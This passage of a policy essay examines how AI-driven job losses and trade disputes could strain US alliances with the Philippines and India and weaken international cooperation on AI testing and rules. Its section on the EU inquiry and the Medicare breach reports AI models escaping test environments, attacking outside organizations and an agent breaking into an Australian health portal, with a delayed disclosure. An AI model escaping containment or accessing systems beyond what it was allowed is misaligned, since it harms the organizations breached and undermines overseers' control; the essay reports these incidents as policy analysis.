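The alliance is still not safe. About half of Filipinos have confidence in China's leader, Xi Jinping, so a candidate who promised better relations with Beijing could attract support. The outsourcing industry's 1.9 million workers are under 3% of an electorate of nearly 70 million, though their families and the people who work in the shops they use would add to that. If they helped elect another president like Duterte, the alliance could suffer without many voters wanting it to. Filipinos could more easily blame Washington for an American law that taxed outsourcing than for a client's decision to buy software.

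### India

India has no defence treaty with the United States. The two countries cooperate mainly through joint exercises, Indian arms purchases and meetings with Australia and Japan in a group called the Quad. By Long's reasoning, India should be less willing than the Philippines to accept economic harm for the sake of security.

A recent dispute between the United States and India provides a partial test. In August 2025 the United States raised its tariffs on most Indian goods to 50%, partly to punish India for buying Russian oil. Days later Prime Minister Narendra Modi made his first visit to China in seven years. But in October, while the tariffs were still in force, India and the United States signed a ten-year framework for defence cooperation. Those tariffs put much heavier pressure on Indian goods exporters than AI has so far put on Indian software companies.

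Indian opinion of the United States is lukewarm. In Pew's survey, 45% of Indians viewed it favourably, 39% had confidence in Trump and only 18% approved of his handling of tariffs. India was the only one of 17 middle-income countries where fewer than half said that the United States interferes in other countries' affairs, according to The Wire's *The World Has Lost Faith in Trump, India Remains Uncertain*.

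China has even less appeal in India than in the Philippines. Only 25% of Indians have confidence in Xi, and Indian and Chinese soldiers killed one another on their disputed border in 2020. Russia is a more plausible alternative. It has traditionally supplied India with weapons, and 51% of Indians have confidence in Vladimir Putin. India could also rely more on itself. After the United States restricted Indian exports in 2018 and 2019, India imposed tariffs in return, and Modi later called self-reliance the only path.

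If AI destroyed many software jobs in Bengaluru, an Indian government could respond by postponing an arms purchase, buying Russian equipment or staying away from a Quad meeting. It could give a different reason each time, without announcing that the relationship had changed.

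## Could trade friction weaken cooperation on AI rules and safety?

Trade friction has already interrupted one AI agreement between allies. In December 2025 the United States suspended a technology deal with Britain to get concessions on trade, though the two countries' AI testers kept working together. Nobody has yet shown that AI job losses have harmed cooperation on AI rules, so the claim that they could do so rests on precedents and argument.

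### What governments do together

Britain held the first international AI summit in 2023, and South Korea, France and India have hosted others. The summits produce non-binding declarations, and the United States and Britain refused to sign the 2025 Paris declaration. In New Delhi in February 2026, American officials mainly promoted US AI exports. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) lists a new World Bank fund and loan programmes to help other countries adopt AI, as well as Peace Corps technical volunteers.

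In 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created a yearly dialogue among governments and a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess the evidence on AI. It scheduled the first two dialogues for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The United States was one of only two countries to vote against appointing the panel's members. The US argued that the UN was exceeding its mandate, an objection unrelated to trade.

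The most practical cooperation takes place among government bodies that test AI models. Britain's AI Security Institute lists ten members of their international network (UK AISI, 2026): Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. China, the other main AI exporter, does not belong. The members started the network in 2024 as a group of "AI Safety Institutes". A year later they replaced "safety" with "measurement, evaluation and science" and made Britain the coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

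In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. That effort would require more trust between governments than a summit declaration, because each government would want proof that companies in other countries were slowing down too.

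### Tariffs in answer to digital rules

On 23 July 2026 the European Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest online platforms. Google had favoured its own shopping, hotel, transport and sports services in search results. It had also restricted app developers from telling users about cheaper offers outside its app store, according to a Chinese news report, 冯 (2026), in *特朗普威胁对欧盟加征巨额报复性关税，为何又是“301调查”？*

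The next day, President Trump announced a trade investigation of the EU, accusing it of "robbing" American companies and taxpayers (CBS News, *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*, 2026). He chose Section 301, the law behind the earlier threats over digital taxes, and said he expected to impose high tariffs soon. Members of Congress had already asked for an investigation of the EU's competition and online-content laws (Stanciuc, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*, 2026). Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said the Google fine created uncertainty for the whole EU–US trade deal (Euronews, *Google fine 'creates uncertainty' for EU-US trade deal, USTR says*, 2026).

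Retaliation of this kind tends to hurt companies outside the dispute. Yan Guangpu, a trade consultant whom 冯 interviewed, expects European exporters with no connection to technology to suffer most. But Washington could also target European AI. In a December 2025 threat over EU digital rules, Greer's office named several European companies that sell freely in the United States, including the French AI company Mistral. It also said that American law allows fees or restrictions on foreign services, according to Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax*.

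Other countries face similar pressure. In its *Notice of Determination in Brazil 301 Investigation* (2026), the US Trade Representative's office concluded that some Brazilian practices justified action. The investigation covers ethanol and illegal deforestation as well as digital trade and electronic payments, so it is hard to tell how much any one rule matters.

### The suspended deal with Britain

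The Technology Prosperity Deal, which the United States and Britain signed in September 2025, links trade and AI safety more closely than the Google case, which concerns online platforms. Its text, the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding*, covers AI, nuclear energy and quantum computing. It includes the partnership between AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which planned to improve methods of measuring AI models, study the most advanced capabilities and exchange staff. Under one clause, the whole deal would take effect only alongside "substantive progress" on a separate trade agreement.

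Washington used that clause three months later. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said Britain had to make progress in the trade talks before the technology deal could resume, according to Free Malaysia Today's *UK looks to restart cooperation after US suspends tech deal* (2025). The reported grievances included Britain's digital services tax and food safety rules (TechRepublic's *US Puts £31B Tech Deal With UK on Hold*). IT Pro's *UK’s ‘Tech Prosperity Deal' with US hits rocky ground* adds that Trump reportedly disliked a British law on harmful online content, and suggests that the suspension may have been a bargaining tactic. Talks had resumed by February 2026, but they began with nuclear and fusion energy, according to domain-b's *US-UK tech prosperity deal talks resume* (2026).

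The suspension seems to have done little damage to AI testing. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* describes an earlier agreement, from 2024, under which the two institutes would develop tests together and exchange staff. In the summer of 2026, UK AISI published a joint assessment with CAISI of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, which found that it trailed the leading American closed models in cyber capability.

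Cooperation was easy in this case because both governments wanted to know what a Chinese model could do. A joint test that embarrassed an American company during a trade dispute would be harder to publish.

### When a safety rule looks like protection

Governments have argued for decades about whether particular safety rules are disguised trade barriers. In 1989 the EU banned imports of beef from cattle treated with growth hormones. The United States objected that the ban kept out American beef without a scientific basis. Judges at the World Trade Organization ruled against the EU in 1998, mainly because it had not based the ban on a proper risk assessment. In 1999 the United States put 100% tariffs on about $117 million a year of European goods, including Roquefort cheese. The EU kept the ban, and the two sides did not reach a settlement until 2009, but the dispute stayed mostly within agriculture.

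A similar argument over AI would be harder to settle because AI has few agreed international standards. WTO rules presume that a food safety measure is legitimate if it follows such a standard. The testing network could eventually help to write some for AI, but until then a government accused of protectionism would have little besides its own judgement to defend its rules.

The EU's AI Act shows why accusations of protectionism are likely. The law puts extra duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, and presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations is one of them. The companies above this threshold are mostly American or Chinese, though France's Mistral has probably passed it too.

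Suppose the EU required every developer above the threshold to test whether its model can break into computers. Mistral and OpenAI would both have to pay for the tests, so the rule would be fairly easy to defend. If the EU also required a European-owned company to run them, American officials would have a stronger case against the rule, because a tester's nationality doesn't make a test more accurate. European officials could answer that foreign testers might leak secrets. These disputes last because both sides have plausible arguments.

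ITIF's *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026) sets out the American complaint in full. ITIF, a Washington think tank partly funded by technology companies, wants a Section 301 case against the Digital Markets Act if talks with the European Commission fail. It also considers the EU–US Trade and Technology Council, which began in 2021, a failure "after reams of meetings". The council produced a joint plan for evaluating AI in 2022, but it last met in April 2024, and the Trump administration did not revive it. Any forum that replaced it would again have to handle both AI standards and trade grievances.

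So far, the disputes over protectionism have concerned competition, online content, taxes and food. No government appears to have brought a trade case against an AI safety rule.

### A share of the gains as the price of joining

If the United States asked India and the Philippines to help enforce limits on the strongest AI models after both had lost contracts to American AI, the two countries could refuse until they received a share of the profits. No government is known to have made this demand over lost jobs, but poorer countries have struck similar bargains over other dangers.

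When governments agreed in 1987 to cut chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, China and India stayed out, partly because substitutes cost more. In 1990 the treaty's members created a fund of $160 million to help poorer countries switch, and promised another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The treaty also restricted its members' trade in these chemicals with outsiders. These trade restrictions helped cooperation in this case because they enforced the safety agreement itself.

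Indonesia's dispute with the World Health Organization is a closer parallel to AI testing. In early 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing samples of the H5N1 bird flu virus, because foreign companies could use them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. In 2011 WHO members agreed on a system in which manufacturers that benefit from shared samples contribute vaccines, medicines or money. Indonesia got much of what it wanted, but for part of those four years scientists had worse information about a dangerous virus.

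China, India and Indonesia all had something that others needed. The Philippines does not train frontier models, so its refusal to sign would hardly weaken a limit on training them. India has more bargaining power because it has a huge market, many skilled programmers and data centres that could run open-weight models outside any agreement.

The sums would also be much larger. Amodei's idea of a 3% levy on AI revenue would raise about $3.2 billion a year from Anthropic and OpenAI together, if their sales stayed at the level of the third quarter of 2026. That is a fifth of what the Philippines alone would lose in exports if AI replaced all its contact centres. The programmes that Washington announced in New Delhi would not fill that gap, because they help other countries adopt AI rather than helping workers who have lost their jobs to it.

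### Who sees the test results

The US government has better access to unreleased American models than most of its allies do. In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test their models before release, as Anthropic and OpenAI already did. CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments by then, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute also tests some American models, but most governments depend on what the companies or the US government choose to tell them.

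A trade dispute could make American officials more cautious about sharing AI safety findings with Europe. If CAISI found that a model could help criminals break into banks, it would have good reason to warn European officials. But it might tell them less if it expected the Commission to use the finding to fine the developer, especially during a tariff dispute. European officials might in turn withhold findings from their own inspections. This is speculative, since no published case shows a government withholding AI test results because of a trade dispute.

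The network's joint tests weakly suggest that the United States is distancing itself from the group. UK AISI lists the participants in the third exercise, which tested AI agents, as Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and Britain. The United States belongs to the network but is not on the list. Its absence could be unrelated to trade, because the Trump administration had reorganized the American institute and changed its priorities in mid-2025.

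Allies can also cooperate on AI safety without going through the United States. In May 2026 Australia and Britain agreed to share information on new AI capabilities and risks and on how best to test AI systems, according to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026). Australia was still setting up its own AI safety institute at the time.

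### The EU inquiry and the Medicare breach

Two recent disputes show that AI can cause friction between allies even when no one loses a job to it. Both began when AI agents from American companies broke into other organizations' computers.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and breached Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organizations. In October the EU's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act, asked both companies for more information. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a post on the blog Bot Mutiny that relays Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), reports that the office had found the documents they volunteered insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge of digital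 policy, said the questions covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models.

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the Commission is preparing formal investigations, which could open in December or slip to January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies. Its legal position is uncertain because the AI Act exempts research and the escapes happened during tests. Lawyers were already disputing whether the law applied when *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) described the inquiry in October. The Commission could argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research.

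The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide sales in the previous financial year. Based on 2025 sales, Anthropic's maximum fine would be about $138 million if the Commission decided this month. If it decided in 2027, the maximum would be about $1.5 billion, assuming sales in the fourth quarter of 2026 match those of the third. That is more than the Google fine that led Trump to announce a trade investigation. But the US government might defend Anthropic less eagerly than Google, since the Commerce Department barred foreigners from Anthropic's newest models in June.

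Australia has complained that OpenAI took months to report a breach. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent hacked a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance, and opened public and non-public files, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026). The government did not learn of it until September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that nobody's personal information was believed to have been exposed at that stage (*OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, SBS News, 2026). He was angrier about the delay, which he called "way too long" (*Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, Kobie, 2026).

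Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (2026) reports that Albanese described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Emails and texts in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) show delays and worry among officials in Canberra. In November, the magazine reported that the government was planning a crackdown on AI.

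Albanese directed his complaint at OpenAI and took it to the organization where governments are trying to agree on common rules. Australia remained a close American ally, and the breach strengthened its case for regulation. If Washington treated the resulting rules as a trade barrier, Australia's dispute with OpenAI could become a dispute with the United States.

### Would cooperation survive a dispute over jobs?

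Technical cooperation has survived worse economic conflicts than today's. The United States has imposed sanctions on Russia since 2014 and tightened them sharply in 2022, but the two countries still run the International Space Station together. The station relies on American solar power and Russian engines, so neither side could easily manage alone. Countries do not depend on each other in this way to test AI. An American institute can test an American model without German or Japanese help, although it would learn less about how the model performs in other languages or what problems it causes abroad.

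Relations between the United States and China suggest that political shocks can harm cooperation more than tariffs do. In May 2019, during their tariff war, China put all fentanyl-type drugs under legal control, as Washington had asked. It broke off cooperation on drugs in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. This is only one case, and China may have made the drug concession to help the trade talks, but the American security treaty with Japan also survived the trade disputes of the 1980s.

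Countries that import AI have a common interest in regulating it. Germany, Australia and Japan all buy models designed abroad, and their governments bear the consequences if those models fail. The third joint testing exercise, with nine participants and no Americans, shows that importers can do useful work together without the largest exporter. But they have much less power over the exporter's companies. They can set rules for access to their own markets, but those are the rules Washington is most likely to answer with tariffs.

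Anger about jobs might also increase support for rules. In the experiment by Battiston and colleagues, a politician's warning about lost jobs made people more likely to want political intervention. Voters who want their government to control AI might support international agreements too, but the survey did not ask about them. In Steinberg and Tan's experiments in China, however, reminders of American trade restrictions lowered support for cooperation on technology. Neither study measured how people who had lost work to foreign AI felt about safety agreements.

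Angry workers may also want rules that protect their jobs but do little for AI safety. A law requiring a person to decide every insurance claim could protect some of the German claims handlers, but it would not stop an AI agent from breaking into a government portal. Ministers have limited time and political capital, and a fight with Washington over job protections would leave them less of both for safety rules.
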